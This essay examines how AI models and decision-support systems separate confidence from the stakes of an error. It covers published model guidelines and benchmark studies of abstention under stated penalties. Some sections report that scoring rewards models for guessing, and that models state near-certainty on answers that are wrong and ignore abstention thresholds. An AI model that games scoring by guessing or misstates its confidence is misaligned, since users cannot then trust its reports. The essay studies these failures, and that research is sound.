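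A vague hedge is ambiguous. "The dose is possibly 180 mg" could mean that the assistant is making a weak guess, or it could be a cautious way of phrasing an answer the assistant is sure of. The nurse can't tell whether to look for another dose or just confirm this one. Rudner's argument implies that the stakes may make it wrong to state the dose flatly, but the honest alternative is to add the 90% figure or the warning.

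### What OpenAI and Anthropic ask for

OpenAI and Anthropic publish documents that describe how they want their models to behave. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (October 2025) gives incorrect medication dosages as an example of a mistake an assistant could make even when it understands the task. Its suggested ways to reduce the impact of such mistakes include trying to avoid factual and reasoning errors, expressing uncertainty, and giving users what they need to make their own informed decisions. These measures are similar to checking harder and warning the user, and none requires the assistant to claim more doubt than it has.

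The Model Spec's 2025 versions also give the rule of thumb that an assistant should mention uncertainty whenever doing so would, or should, influence what the user does. This makes the stakes a reason to voice existing uncertainty. A 10% chance of error should affect what the nurse does but not what a film fan does, so the assistant should mention it to the nurse.

OpenAI also asks for a particularly cautious approach to expressing uncertainty when errors could have significant real-world consequences. That could mean the assistant should mention even small doubts, or that it should sound more doubtful than it is. The first reading fits better, because the same guidance requires the assistant's statements to convey its level of confidence. But a developer who trained a model to follow only the instruction about caution could still produce one that overstates its doubts.

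OpenAI published a later revision on October 29, 2026, and its *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* announces that the guidance now follows five underlying values. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), honesty and transparency include being truthful about the model's uncertainty, while minimising harm includes considering the foreseeable consequences of its actions. Uncertainty and consequences therefore fall mainly under different values. For the drug dose, honesty would require stating the 90%, and minimising harm would be a reason to add the warning or look up the label.

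Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, finds this revision similar to an earlier version in philosophy and practice, but notes that the five values often conflict. The revision addresses one such conflict in a passage Mowshowitz quotes, where OpenAI warns that a model undermines human agency if it privately decides what someone "really" wants and substitutes its own judgment. The model can instead point out overlooked consequences and help the user reflect. By this standard, an assistant that is 90% confident should say so, tell the nurse what an overdose would do, and let her decide whether to check the label, rather than say 60% to make her check.

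Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models, published in January 2026, addresses the degree of confidence more directly. It treats calibration as part of honesty. Claude should acknowledge uncertainty or ignorance when relevant, and should avoid conveying a belief with more or less confidence than it has. The second requirement rules out the 60% answer, however good the motive. The stakes can still affect whether uncertainty is relevant enough to mention. But the constitution also counts unnecessary warnings, disclaimers and caveats as unhelpful, so high stakes don't justify a warning that doesn't help the reader.

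Both companies therefore treat stakes mainly as a reason to voice uncertainty or take more care, and neither clearly tells its models to change how much confidence they express. These documents describe the companies' aims, and OpenAI acknowledged in 2025 that its models did not yet fully follow the Model Spec. In *Introducing Model Spec Evals* (2026), Guo and Wolfe call the Model Spec a "north star" and present tests of how closely the models follow it.

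### Warnings on every answer

The most familiar warning in AI systems is the medical disclaimer, such as "I'm not a doctor, and this isn't medical advice". Sonali Sharma and colleagues (2025) measured how often models released between 2022 and 2025 included one. They used 500 medical questions and 1,500 images, split equally among mammograms, chest X-rays and photographs of skin conditions. They counted only statements that the AI was not qualified to give medical advice, not suggestions to see a doctor.

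For the questions, the share of answers with a disclaimer fell from 26.3% in 2022 to 0.97% in 2025. For the images, it fell from 19.6% in 2023 to 1.05% in 2025. Disclaimers were also less common for emergencies and drug interactions than for mental health. If models had been using them to mark the most dangerous questions, emergencies and drug interactions should have had among the highest disclaimer rates.

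Sharma and colleagues consider disclaimers an important safeguard and want developers to adapt them to the clinical context. Their figures show that one kind of warning has almost disappeared, but not that models now express more confidence in their medical answers. A disclaimer describes what the assistant is, so it applies equally to an answer that is 60% likely to be right and one that is 99% likely. A model could drop the disclaimer and still tell a nurse that it was 90% sure and that she should check the label.

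A warning that appears on every answer can't help a user tell good answers from bad ones. Suppose an assistant answers 1,000 questions about drug doses and gets 50 wrong. If every answer has a warning, an answer with a warning is 5% likely to be wrong, which is the overall error rate. Now suppose the assistant warns only about the 100 answers it is least sure of, and these include 40 of the mistakes. An answer with a warning is then 40% likely to be wrong, compared with about 1.1% for an answer without one.

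The warning to check every answer may still be good advice. Suppose each mistake does 100 units of harm, and each check takes effort equivalent to 1 unit of harm and always catches any mistake. Checking all 1,000 answers then takes 1,000 units of effort. Checking only the 100 flagged answers takes 100 units but misses ten mistakes, which do 1,000 units of harm, for a total of 1,100. With stakes this high, users should check even the answers that are probably right.

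But this assumes that users have time to check every answer. If the nurses on a ward can check only 100 of the 1,000 answers, the universal warning doesn't help them choose which. Checking 100 at random finds about five mistakes, for a total loss of 4,600 units, while checking the 100 that the assistant flagged finds 40, for a total loss of 1,100. Users who have followed many needless warnings may also stop checking, much as repeated false alarms made people less willing to follow weather advice.

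A universal warning can inform a new user about the assistant's general reliability. A nurse who believes that only one answer in 200 is wrong has no reason to check, since the burden of checking is 1 unit and the harm it would prevent averages 0.5. If the warning leads her to realise that one in 20 is wrong, she should start checking. Seeing the warning again may remind her of this, but it gives her no new information. "About one in 20 of these answers is wrong" would be more informative than "AI can make mistakes", which is true at any error rate above zero.

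Even a selective warning can be ambiguous. Suppose the assistant adds "please confirm this with a pharmacist" whenever the probability of a mistake multiplied by its harm reaches 1 unit. An answer with a 1% chance of doing 100 units of harm gets the same warning as one with a 20% chance of doing 5. Like a blended score, the warning combines probability and harm, so the user can't tell how much each contributed. A user who has no pharmacist to ask might reasonably rely on the second answer, where a mistake would do little damage, but would want to know that the first could be fatal if wrong. The assistant can resolve the ambiguity by stating both the probability and the harm, for example "I'm 99% sure, but an overdose could be fatal" or "there's a one in five chance that this is wrong, though a mistake would do little harm".

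## What language models do when told the cost of an error

An assistant that keeps probability and stakes separate should respond when an error would be more serious by changing what it does, for example by checking its answer or declining to give one. Researchers can test this by telling a language model how many points it will lose for a wrong answer. If the model separates probability from stakes, a higher penalty should make it abstain more often without changing its stated confidence.

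The usual version of the test gives 1 point for a correct answer, −λ for a wrong one and 0 for abstaining, so the action threshold is λ / (1 + λ). Suppose a model is 40%, 60%, 80% and 95% sure of its answers to four questions.

| Penalty for a wrong answer | Threshold | Answers it should give |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | All four |
| 1 | 50% | The 60%, 80% and 95% answers |
| 3 | 75% | The 80% and 95% answers |
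| 9 | 90% | The 95% answer |
| 100 | 99% | None |

The model's stated percentages should be the same in every row. If the model mixed the stakes into its confidence, its stated percentage might drop from 80% to 60% once the penalty reached 9.

### Putting the penalty in the prompt

A model needs information about a penalty to respond to it. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026) points out that most popular benchmarks give 1 point for a correct answer and nothing for a wrong answer or an abstention, so a guess can raise a model's score but never lower it. On SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions, OpenAI's o4-mini was slightly more accurate than GPT-5-mini, but GPT-5-mini abstained more and made far fewer errors. Developers who choose models by such scores will tend to choose ones that guess.

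Kalai and colleagues propose open rubrics, which state the scoring rule beside each question. The rule can penalize wrong answers or give partial credit for abstaining. A penalty of 3 is equivalent to 75% credit, since in both cases the model should answer only if it is more than 75% likely to be right.

In tests on SimpleQA with confidence thresholds of 0%, 50%, 75% and 90%, Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5 abstained more as the threshold rose. With a penalty of 1 point per wrong answer, GPT-5 averaged 0.05 points per question when the prompt didn't mention the scoring and 0.18 when it did, and Grok 4 went from 0.02 to 0.22. At thresholds of 75% and 90%, however, all four models scored below zero, so they would have done better to abstain on every question.

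A negative score can mean that a model ignores the threshold, or that it applies the threshold correctly but is overconfident. Suppose a model is 95% sure of each of 100 answers, but only 70 are right. With a penalty of 9, the threshold is 90%, so the model follows the rule by answering everything and scores 70 − 30 × 9, or −200. To tell the two failures apart, a researcher has to record the model's confidence as well as its decision.

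Stating the penalty for errors also changes which methods look worthwhile. When GPT-5 answered each question twice and abstained if its answers disagreed, its accuracy fell from 0.49 to 0.42. With a stated penalty of 1 per error, the same method raised its score from 0.18 to 0.30.

Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that users rarely specify a threshold. A nurse who asks about a dose doesn't say how bad a mistake would be, so the assistant has to infer this from the question. A model that does well with stated penalties could still get this inference wrong.

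### Steady confidence and steady answering

In January 2026, Wang and colleagues published RiskEval, which records both confidence and decisions. They tested ten models, with penalties of up to 100:

- from OpenAI, GPT-5-mini, GPT-5-nano and GPT-4.1-mini
- from Google, Gemini 3 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Gemma 3n
- from other developers, Llama 4 Maverick, Qwen3-Next in its reasoning mode, and DeepSeek-V3.2 with and without reasoning.

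The questions came from Humanity's Last Exam (very hard academic questions), GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) and GSM8K (school maths). The prompt gave the penalty but not the threshold, and asked for an answer and a confidence level.

Stated confidence hardly changed as the penalty rose, as separation predicts. But abstention hardly changed either, and the models still answered almost every question at penalties where they should have declined most of them. Telling the models to use their confidence to decide whether to abstain made almost no difference.

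They then used a rule, rather than the models' own choices, to decide when to abstain, replacing any answer with a stated confidence below λ / (1 + λ) with an abstention. The table shows results for six of the models on Humanity's Last Exam, averaged over penalties of 10 and above. The score is the average number of points divided by 1 + λ, so always abstaining scores 0 and always being wrong scores close to −1.

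| Model | Average stated confidence | Decisions that fit the model's own confidence | Score when the model decided | Score with the outside rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 89% | 40% | −0.52 | −0.17 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 85% | 62% | −0.78 | −0.46 |
| GPT-5-mini | 67% | 26% | −0.54 | −0.09 |
| GPT-5-nano | 51% | 19% | −0.69 | −0.004 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 91% | 15% | −0.85 | −0.17 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 (reasoning) | 76% | 12% | −0.61 | −0.03 |

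The confidence threshold for answering is about 91% at a penalty of 10 and higher at larger penalties. GPT-5-mini's confidence averaged 67%, so it should have declined most questions, and the outside rule made it do so. The rule works only because the penalty had not already lowered the model's stated confidence; otherwise, the penalty would have been counted twice.

The rule improved all ten models' scores, but they all stayed below zero, which is worse than abstaining on every question. The rule can't prevent wrong answers that a model gives with near-certainty. Gemini 2.5 Flash is the clearest example, with the worst score under the rule even though its decisions matched its own confidence more often than any other model's. The rule was more useful on GPQA Diamond, where the models knew more. Averaged over all penalties, it raised GPT-5-mini's score from 0.25 to 0.32, and nine of the ten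 models scored above zero.

### Separation or insensitivity

If a model's stated confidence stays the same at every penalty, the model may be leaving the stakes out of its estimate, or it may give much the same number whatever the prompt contains. Researchers can tell which by varying the evidence as well as the penalty.

RiskEval's benchmarks differ in difficulty, so its results allow a rough check of whether a model's stated confidence reflects uncertainty but not stakes. GPT-5-mini's confidence seems to, because it averaged 69% on Humanity's Last Exam and 86% on GPQA Diamond but didn't respond to the penalty. The model was still far too confident on the harder questions. GPT-4.1-mini's confidence didn't respond to the penalty either, but it barely responded to difficulty. The model stated 91% on Humanity's Last Exam and 92% on GPQA Diamond, although its calibration error was 0.83 and 0.26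 respectively.

In *When Confidence Fails*, Tahermazandarani, Mahmood and colleagues (2026) changed the evidence more directly, using 500 questions from Indian medical entrance exams. In one experiment they added warnings to the prompt, the strongest saying that the information might not be enough for a definite diagnosis. GPT-5's average confidence fell from 80.9% to 79.8%, and GPT-4o's from 90.9% to 89.5%. The researchers treat these small drops as a failure to register uncertainty. But the clinical details were the same and the models' accuracy hardly changed, so the models had little reason to be less confident.

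In their other experiment, they replaced the correct option in each question with "Insufficient information to determine the correct answer", so none of the remaining medical answers could be right. Average confidence fell to 69% for GPT-5 but only to 86% for GPT-4o, and it rose from 98.7% to 99.8% for Mistral 7B, a small open model. GPT-5 still picked a wrong medical answer for 81% of the questions. Some models may have avoided the new option because it was inaccurate, since the questions were complete and only the correct answer was missing. That might justify choosing another option, but it wouldn't justify being almost certain of it.

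If a model's confidence stays the same as the penalty for an error rises, that is therefore a good sign only if its confidence drops when the evidence gets worse. GPT-5 partly meets that condition, and Mistral 7B doesn't.

### Offering abstention and raising the threshold

The RiskEval models had to work out the threshold from the penalty, so they may have failed at the arithmetic. *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (Moon, 2026) gave models the threshold itself. The main experiments used four small open models (OLMo 3 7B, OLMo 2 7B, Tulu 3 8B and SmolLM3 3B), each at three stages of training. The prompts followed Kalai and colleagues' wording, which tells the model to abstain if its probability of being correct is below the threshold. Some prompts also told the model to reply with only its answer or "I abstain".

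The table gives the average share of 500 factual questions on which the models abstained.

| Prompt | No scoring rule | Threshold 50% | Threshold 75% | Threshold 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without the "I abstain" line | 4% | 24% | 20% | 19% |
| With the "I abstain" line | 54% | 93% | 91% | 92% |

At a threshold of 75%, the extra line raised abstention from 20% to 91%. Raising the threshold from 50% to 90% should have made the models abstain more, but it lowered abstention by 0.8 percentage points with the line and by 5.5 points without it. The models were therefore mostly responding to the offer of a way to abstain, rather than to the stakes of an error. Other changes of wording also mattered more than the threshold. A line that allowed the models to say "I don't know", without giving a threshold, led to 55% abstention.

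Without the extra line, the models sometimes declined a question at a lower confidence threshold and answered it at a higher one. No fixed level of confidence can explain this, because an answer that meets a 90% threshold also meets a 50% one. This happened with 13.5% of questions on average, and with 40% for one version of a model.

Poor self-knowledge can't be the whole explanation. In another experiment, Moon showed each model its own answer, told it the probability that the answer was correct, stated the threshold, and asked whether to give the answer or abstain. A model told that its answer has a 70% chance of being correct should give it at a threshold of 50% and withhold it at 90%. On a scale where 0 means ignoring the threshold and 1 means following it exactly, the models averaged 0.04. They averaged 0.18 when the prompt described the same choice without an actual question. Qwen3-14B,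 a larger model, reached 0.46 when shown its own answers. But when it had to judge its own chance of being right, raising the threshold from 50% to 90% increased its abstention by only 3.4 points.

Moon also tried a rule applied outside the models to decide which answers to give. It used the probability each model gave to "True" when asked whether its own answer was correct, recalibrated against questions with known answers. The rule did let through fewer answers as the threshold rose, with 46% at a threshold of 50%, 17% at 75% and 4% at 90%. Those answers were right 71%, 82% and 89% of the time, respectively. At the 50% threshold the rule clearly beat the "I abstain" prompt, under which the models answered only 7% of the questions. At 75% the two were too close to separate.

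The rule failed when it was calibrated on one set of questions and used on another. Moon recalibrated the figures on TriviaQA and applied them to PopQA, whose questions range from well-known subjects to obscure ones. At a threshold of 75%, the rule let through 29% of the answers, and the result was worse than never answering. Calibrating on PopQA and testing on TriviaQA made the rule too cautious, though it still beat the "I abstain" prompt at 50%. A raw score of 0.9 might mean an 85% chance of being right about a famous film but a 50% chance of being right about a forgotten one. A hospital that calibrated an outside rule on common infections could have the same trouble with rare ones.

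Training the models to follow stated thresholds had mixed results. Moon trained OLMo 3 with examples at thresholds of 50% and 90%. It then answered 31% of questions at the 50% threshold but only 17% at 30%, where it should have answered more. A version trained at four thresholds did better, answering 64% at 30%, 27% at 50% and 5% at 75%. But adding "Keep your reply to a few words" to the 75% prompt made it answer 93% of the questions, so a developer could not rely on it to withhold answers when errors are serious.

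### Evidence that confidence drives abstention

Other experiments found that models do use their confidence to decide whether to answer. In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-4o, Gemma 3 27B, DeepSeek 671B and Qwen 80B a four-option version of SimpleQA. They measured each model's confidence before mentioning abstention, then asked the same questions with abstention as a fifth option. GPT-4o abstained on 57% of the questions, mostly those on which its confidence had been lower. A 10-point rise in confidence reduced its chance of abstaining by about 12 points. Confidence predicted abstention much better than the question's difficulty or subject did.

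To test whether confidence was causing the model to abstain or answer, the researchers altered Gemma 3 27B's internal activity while it answered. They measured how that activity differed between questions where the model was confident and questions where it was not, then added or subtracted the difference. Abstention fell from 66.5% with the strongest push towards low confidence to 7% with the strongest push towards high confidence. This is strong evidence that something in that difference controls abstention, but weaker evidence that confidence alone is responsible. The researchers chose the questions partly by how much probability the model gave to abstaining, so the added activity may have directly pushed the model towards abstaining or answering.

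The researchers also stated confidence thresholds from 0% to 100%, and models abstained more often as the threshold rose. For GPT-4o, the threshold and the model's own confidence had about equal influence on whether it abstained. It should have answered whenever its confidence exceeded the threshold, but the researchers estimate that when it was 80% sure, it was as likely to abstain as to answer at a threshold of 46%. Moon notes that GPT-4o abstained on 47% of the questions at a threshold of 10%, although a blind guess among four options is right 25% of the time.

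These results do not necessarily contradict RiskEval and Moon's experiments, because a model can be more inclined to abstain when it is less sure and still set its threshold in the wrong place. Kumaran and colleagues also made the task easier by stating the threshold directly in the prompt, telling the model to rate its confidence silently first, and making abstention a numbered option. Even then, their original prompt had little effect on Gemma, which abstained on fewer than 5% of questions until the threshold reached 80%. They wrote 20 new versions and used the one that produced the most abstention at a threshold of 100%.

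In a 2025 study that Moon summarises, Cheng-Kuang Wu and colleagues found that leading models of the time refused more multiple-choice questions as the penalty for a wrong answer grew, but not in the way that would have earned them the most points. The models chose better when they faced the decision on its own, or when the researchers split the task into answering, estimating confidence and working out the expected score. Decision analysts recommend a similar separation of steps for people.

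Kumaran and colleagues' experiment also shows how stakes can affect a hidden confidence signal. They mainly measured confidence by the probability a model gave to each option. Once abstention is an option, the answers must share the total probability with it. If a high threshold leads the model to put 60% on abstaining, no answer can have more than 40%, however good the evidence for it. The researchers avoided this by using the confidence they had measured earlier. A developer who read the probabilities after stating the stakes would unintentionally get a score that mixes confidence with stakes.

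### What a guessing rate shows

A simpler measure is how often a model guesses when it doesn't know the answer. Kalai and colleagues report that o4-mini answered almost every SimpleQA question and got more than three-quarters of them wrong.

The guessing rate matters more as the penalty for errors rises. Suppose two models each answer 50 of 100 questions correctly. One guesses wrongly on 60% of the rest and the other on 4%, and both abstain otherwise. If a correct answer earns one point and an abstention earns none, the models score 20 and 48 when each error loses one point, and −220 and 32 when each error loses nine.

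A low guessing rate doesn't show that a model takes account of the stakes. A model that often abstains whatever the penalty would also have a low rate, and it would wrongly abstain when a wrong guess carries no penalty. To see whether a model adjusts, researchers have to test it at several stated penalties. Neither RiskEval nor the experiments by Kalai, Kumaran and Moon covered the leading models of late 2026. Gemini 3 Flash, one of the newest models tested, came out in December 2025.

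### The same odds in different words

A system that bases its advice on probability and stakes should give the same advice whenever both are the same. Zhang, Cui and colleagues tested this in *Same Probabilities, Different Advice* (October 2026), using 240 invented decisions about health, money, careers and legal rights. They described each either as a gain, such as a 60% chance of success, or as a loss, such as a 40% chance of not succeeding. The models had to recommend "yes", "no" or "uncertain" and rate their confidence in the recommendation from 1 to 5.

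The researchers tested GPT-4o-mini, GPT-4.1-mini, GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash and Qwen3-VL-235B. Each model answered gain, loss and neutral versions of the same decision at the same probability. In 32.4% of the 6,644 groups with valid answers to all three versions, the recommendation changed between "yes", "no" and "uncertain". The rate ranged from 22% for Qwen3-VL-235B to 63% for GPT-4o-mini. Direct switches between "yes" and "no" were rare, at 0.6%. Nearly all the changes involved "uncertain". In the most common change, the model answered "uncertain" when the prompt described a gain and "no" when it described a loss.

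Chance variation explains only a small part of this. In a follow-up with three of the models, repeated answers to the same wording disagreed 7% of the time, compared with 34% for answers to different wordings.

The models' confidence ratings also rose by about a third of a point when the prompt described a loss. The models were rating their own advice, and a firm "no" may get a higher rating than "uncertain", so the rise doesn't mean that the models assigned a higher probability to any claim. People who read a sample of the answers found the loss versions more directive but not clearly more certain. Still, a user who treated the rating as a measure of the evidence would be misled, because the evidence was the same with and without the loss.

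Stating both sides of the probability, as in "a 60% chance of success and a 40% chance of failure", reduced changes in the advice from 34% to 7%, about the same as when one wording was repeated. Telling the models to look past the wording helped less, reducing changes to 23%. The advice became more consistent, but not necessarily better. Most scenarios lacked enough detail about the person's possible gains and losses to set a threshold, so "uncertain" may have been the right answer in many of them under either description.

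## Presenting probability, consequence and recommendation separately

To give consistent advice, a system needs a record of what the user stands to gain or lose. Designers can keep that record separate from the probabilities, so that people can inspect and change it without altering them. Researchers at Stanford and the University of Southern California took this approach in Pathfinder, a program they began in 1983 to help pathologists identify diseases in lymph-node samples.

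### Pathfinder

A pathologist entered what was visible under the microscope, and the program Pathfinder listed the possible diseases, from more than 60, with a probability for each. A separate table held a utility for every combination of true disease and diagnosis. If a patient with a viral infection is diagnosed with cat-scratch disease, the only real harm is a few weeks of needless antibiotics. But if a patient with Hodgkin's disease, a cancer, is diagnosed with mononucleosis, the mistake is often fatal.

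*Toward Normative Expert Systems* (Heckerman, Horvitz and Nathwani, 1992) puts such different harms on one scale by measuring them in micromorts, each a one-in-a-million chance of death. Nathwani, the pathologist whose knowledge went into the program, would pay about $20 to avoid one micromort. For minor harms, he was asked what he would pay to avoid them. An answer of $100 to avoid two weeks of antibiotics made that course equivalent to 5 micromorts. For major harms, he imagined having the disease and being offered a pill that would either cure him or kill him painlessly, and named the risk of death at which he would be indifferent to taking it.

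Sixty diseases give 3,600 combinations. Nathwani cut the number to 1,296 by grouping diseases with the same treatment and outlook, and broke many of the remaining judgments into parts, such as the harm of delaying a treatment. MYCIN's developers had worried about asking busy specialists for extra numbers, and the roughly 60 hours spent on the whole table give some idea of the time this can take.

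Choosing whose utilities to use was harder. Experts dislike being wrong even when the patient would get the same treatment either way, and they worry about lawsuits. Nathwani tried to answer as a patient instead, but his answers represented only one patient's preferences. Suppose the chance of mononucleosis is 90% and the chance of Hodgkin's disease is 10%. Treating for Hodgkin's immediately improves the odds of survival if the patient has it, but the treatment is harsh and often causes sterility, so two patients could reasonably choose differently.

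Replacing one patient's utilities with another's could significantly change the diagnosis that Pathfinder would have recommended, so the researchers did not let it recommend diagnoses. They used the utilities only to suggest which feature the pathologist should look at next, because those suggestions hardly changed. In an informal comparison, the suggestions were often similar even with a crude table that counted only confusions between benign and malignant diseases as errors.

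The burned patient shows how this can happen. At a 10% chance of infection, a doctor without a test should treat the typical patient, for an expected loss of 0.9. Suppose a test catches 90% of infections and gives false alarms in 10% of uninfected patients. Testing first and treating only after a positive result lowers the expected loss to 0.28, so the test is worth 0.62 units before subtracting its cost. For the drug-sensitive patient, needless treatment carries a loss of 6, so a doctor without a test should wait, for an expected loss of 1.9. Testing first lowers this to 0.73, so the test is worth 1.17 units before its cost. The same test is therefore useful for both patients, even though without it the doctor should treat one and wait with the other.

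Heckerman and Nathwani (1991), in *An Evaluation of the Diagnostic Accuracy of Pathfinder*, tried two versions of the program on 53 cases that other pathologists had found hard enough to refer. A less specialised pathologist entered the features. For the evaluation, the researchers calculated the diagnosis with the highest expected utility and compared it with the diagnosis based on Nathwani's own probabilities for the same features. The simpler version, which treated features as independent once the disease was known, agreed in 47 cases. The version that represented the links between features agreed in 50, with an average loss of 16 micromorts per case.

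The comparison shows that the program reproduced its expert's judgment well, but not that either was right, since Nathwani supplied the probabilities, the utilities and the standard. Nathwani had rated the better version's probabilities only about one point higher on a scale from 0 to 10, and that rating alone couldn't establish whether the extra 40 hours of building it were worthwhile. Heckerman and Nathwani used the separate utility table to value the improvement at about $6,000 per case.

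Influence diagrams, which Henrion and colleagues recommend for building such systems, show the same separation. An influence diagram is a belief network with a box added for each decision and a node for the value of the outcome. For the burned patient, arrows would run from "infection" to "test result", from "test result" to the decision to treat, and from "infection" and "treat" to the value. A new study of infection rates would change the probabilities in the "infection" node, while a patient's bad reaction to antibiotics would change only the value node.

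### Acting, asking or staying silent

*Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (Horvitz, 1999) describes LookOut, an assistant for Microsoft's email program. Unlike Pathfinder, which left the decision to people, LookOut had to make some decisions itself. It read each message the user opened and estimated the probability that the user wanted to schedule something. It then did nothing, asked the user, or filled in an appointment.

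Horvitz derives two thresholds from the utilities of these three options. Suppose that doing nothing costs 11 units when the user wanted help, and that filling in an unwanted appointment costs 14. A question costs 3 units when the user wanted help, because of the delay, and 2 when the user didn't. If p is the probability that the user wants help, the expected costs are

- 11p for doing nothing
- 3p + 2(1 − p) for asking
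- 14(1 − p) for acting.

Staying silent and asking are equally good at 20%, and asking and acting are equally good at 80%. LookOut should therefore stay silent below 20%, ask between 20% and 80%, and act above 80%.

The thresholds depend on the situation. Horvitz notes that an unwanted interruption does more harm when the user is concentrating on something else. If that harm rises from 14 to 29 while the harm of asking a question stays the same, the upper threshold rises to 90%. At a probability of 85%, LookOut would then fill in the appointment for an idle user but ask a busy one, with no change in its estimate of what the message means.

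LookOut came with default utilities, but users could replace them or set the two thresholds directly. They were less able to check the probability. The program was first trained on about 500 messages that called for a calendar and 500 that didn't. If only a tenth of someone's real messages call for one, this even split would lead LookOut to estimate 50% when the true probability was 10%, and it would interrupt too often. It kept learning from each user's behaviour, which could correct the error. A user who instead raised the thresholds to stop the interruptions would be using a setting meant to reflect the stakes to compensate for a wrong probability.

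### Weather warnings

Since 2011, the UK's weather service, the Met Office, has based its warnings on the effects of the weather, as it explains in *How are weather warnings categorised?* Forecasters judge how bad the effects could be and how likely they are, and the combination determines whether the warning is yellow, amber or red. A tick in one box of a grid shows both judgments.

The Flood Forecasting Centre uses a similar grid for England and Wales. This version is from its *Flood Guidance Statement* guide of April 2026.

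| Likelihood | Minimal impact | Minor impact | Significant impact | Severe impact |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | Green | Yellow | Amber | Red |
| Medium | Green | Yellow | Amber | Amber |
| Low | Green | Green | Yellow | Amber |
| Very low | Green | Green | Yellow | Yellow |

The colour combines likelihood and impact into one score. Yellow covers five boxes, from minor flooding that forecasters expect to severe flooding that is possible but unlikely. A shopkeeper might ignore the first and move stock upstairs for the second. The centre therefore tells users to look at the likelihood and impact rather than the colour, and the Met Office's *Weather warnings guide* gives the same advice about yellow and amber warnings. Users can find both in the full warning, but not from a coloured map alone.

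Risk analysts have criticised such grids for years. *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?* (Louis Anthony Cox, 2008) showed that they can give very different risks the same rating and can even rank a smaller risk above a larger one. Suppose a severe flood does 1,000 units of damage and a significant flood does 100. If "very low" includes a 15% chance and "medium" includes a 50% chance, then a 15% chance of the severe flood is rated yellow, with an expected loss of 150. A 50% chance of the significant flood gets the higher rating, amber, with an expected loss of 50. Cox also found that a matrix can do worse than ranking risks at random when the worst events are also the rarest, as with floods.

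These numbers are invented, and a flood agency has reasons to prefer warning about probable events. But a council with one set of pumps and two threatened towns would send the pumps to the wrong town if it followed the colours. The grid can also hide a lot of caution. The Flood Forecasting Centre describes a reasonable worst case, and warns that floods will often be less severe than forecast. It therefore discloses its caution, and applies it to the scenario rather than to the probability.

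The colours reflect the stakes for the public as a whole. The Met Office's *What are the National Severe Weather Warning Service Impact tables?* classes extreme heat that harms people vulnerable to it as "significant", and heat that harms everyone as "extreme". For a frail person living alone, the first may be as dangerous as the second. The tables also leave out indirect effects such as school closures, which could matter more to a parent than a flooded road. Both people can adjust for this if they know the likelihood, but not from the colour alone.

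In October 2026 the UK's weather and flood agencies adopted a common warning grid. Lattimore, Millard and colleagues (2026) explain in *Common Warnings Framework for flood risk in England and Wales* that recent storms had shown the need for consistent messages. According to Netweather's *Warning matrix update ensures UK alerts display accurately on smartphones and apps*, the likelihood labels now have a percentage beside them. The change also fixed a fault that made some warnings appear at the wrong level on phones. Apple's and Google's software read the impact word in a UK warning, not its colour, and the old words didn't match the international categories.

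### BI-RADS

Radiologists who read mammograms use a format closer to a probability. The American College of Radiology's Breast Imaging Reporting and Data System (BI-RADS) assigns each result a category, and each of the higher categories has a range for the chance of cancer and a usual next step. These are the ranges in its fifth edition, from 2013.

| Category | Chance of cancer | Usual next step |
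|---|---|---|
| 3, probably benign | Above 0%, up to 2% | Another scan soon, often after six months |
| 4A | Above 2%, up to 10% | Biopsy |
| 4B | Above 10%, up to 50% | Biopsy |
| 4C | Above 50%, below 95% | Biopsy |
| 5, highly suggestive of cancer | 95% or more | Biopsy |

The category depends only on the probability of cancer, so a patient who knows her category can recover the probability range. A more dangerous kind of tumour doesn't move her from 4A to 4B. The stakes affect the advice, which usually changes from waiting to a biopsy at 2%. By the threshold formula, that cutoff makes sense if delaying a cancer diagnosis is 49 times as bad as a needless biopsy.

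Those are the stakes for a typical patient. For a woman who bleeds easily, a needless biopsy might be four times as bad as usual, which would raise her threshold to 4 / (49 + 4), or about 7.5%. Category 4A includes chances above and below that, so she would need to ask the radiologist for a more exact figure. The fifth edition does allow the advice to differ from the category, so a radiologist can report a painful cyst as benign and still recommend draining it.

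Categories 4A, 4B and 4C all lead to a biopsy, so a system that reported only the recommended step would merge them. But the distinction between them helps doctors interpret the biopsy result. Suppose a biopsy misses 2% of cancers and never raises a false alarm. If the chance of cancer was 5% before the biopsy, a benign result lowers it to about 0.1%, and the patient can stop worrying. If it was 80%, a benign result still leaves a chance of about 7%, and the doctor should consider repeating the biopsy.

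### Which format leads to better decisions

Susan Joslyn and Jared LeClerc compared probabilities with plain advice in *Uncertainty Forecasts Improve Weather-Related Decisions and Attenuate the Effects of Forecast Error* (2012). In three experiments, people played the manager of a road-maintenance company who had to decide whether to salt the roads before a cold night. Salting cost $1,000, and failing to salt before a freeze brought a $6,000 penalty. The threshold for salting was therefore about a 17% chance of freezing, well below what most people would call likely.

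Everyone saw a forecast of the overnight low. Some people also saw an estimate of its uncertainty, such as the chance of freezing, and others saw advice on whether to salt. The people with uncertainty estimates made better decisions overall and trusted the forecast more. Compared with people who had only the temperature, they salted more often when they should have and less often when they shouldn't. When the forecasts became less accurate, people grew reluctant to act, but less so if they had the estimates.

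This result is good evidence against the fear that people will always read a low probability as "no". But the participants knew the stakes in dollars. A doctor has no dollar figures to work with, and might do worse with only "10%" than a participant did with a 20% chance of ice. The result therefore supports showing the consequences beside the probability more than showing the probability alone. It also doesn't count against giving advice, since LeClerc and Joslyn's later experiment on false alarms found that people followed advice more readily when it came with a probability.

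Results from studies with AI advice are more mixed. In 2020 Yunfeng Zhang, Vera Liao and Rachel Bellamy asked people to predict whether someone earned more than $50,000 a year, with help from a model. Showing people the model's confidence led them to rely on the model more when it was likely to be right. But their final predictions didn't become more accurate, probably because they knew little that the model didn't. A separately stated probability is most useful to someone who has other evidence or different stakes.

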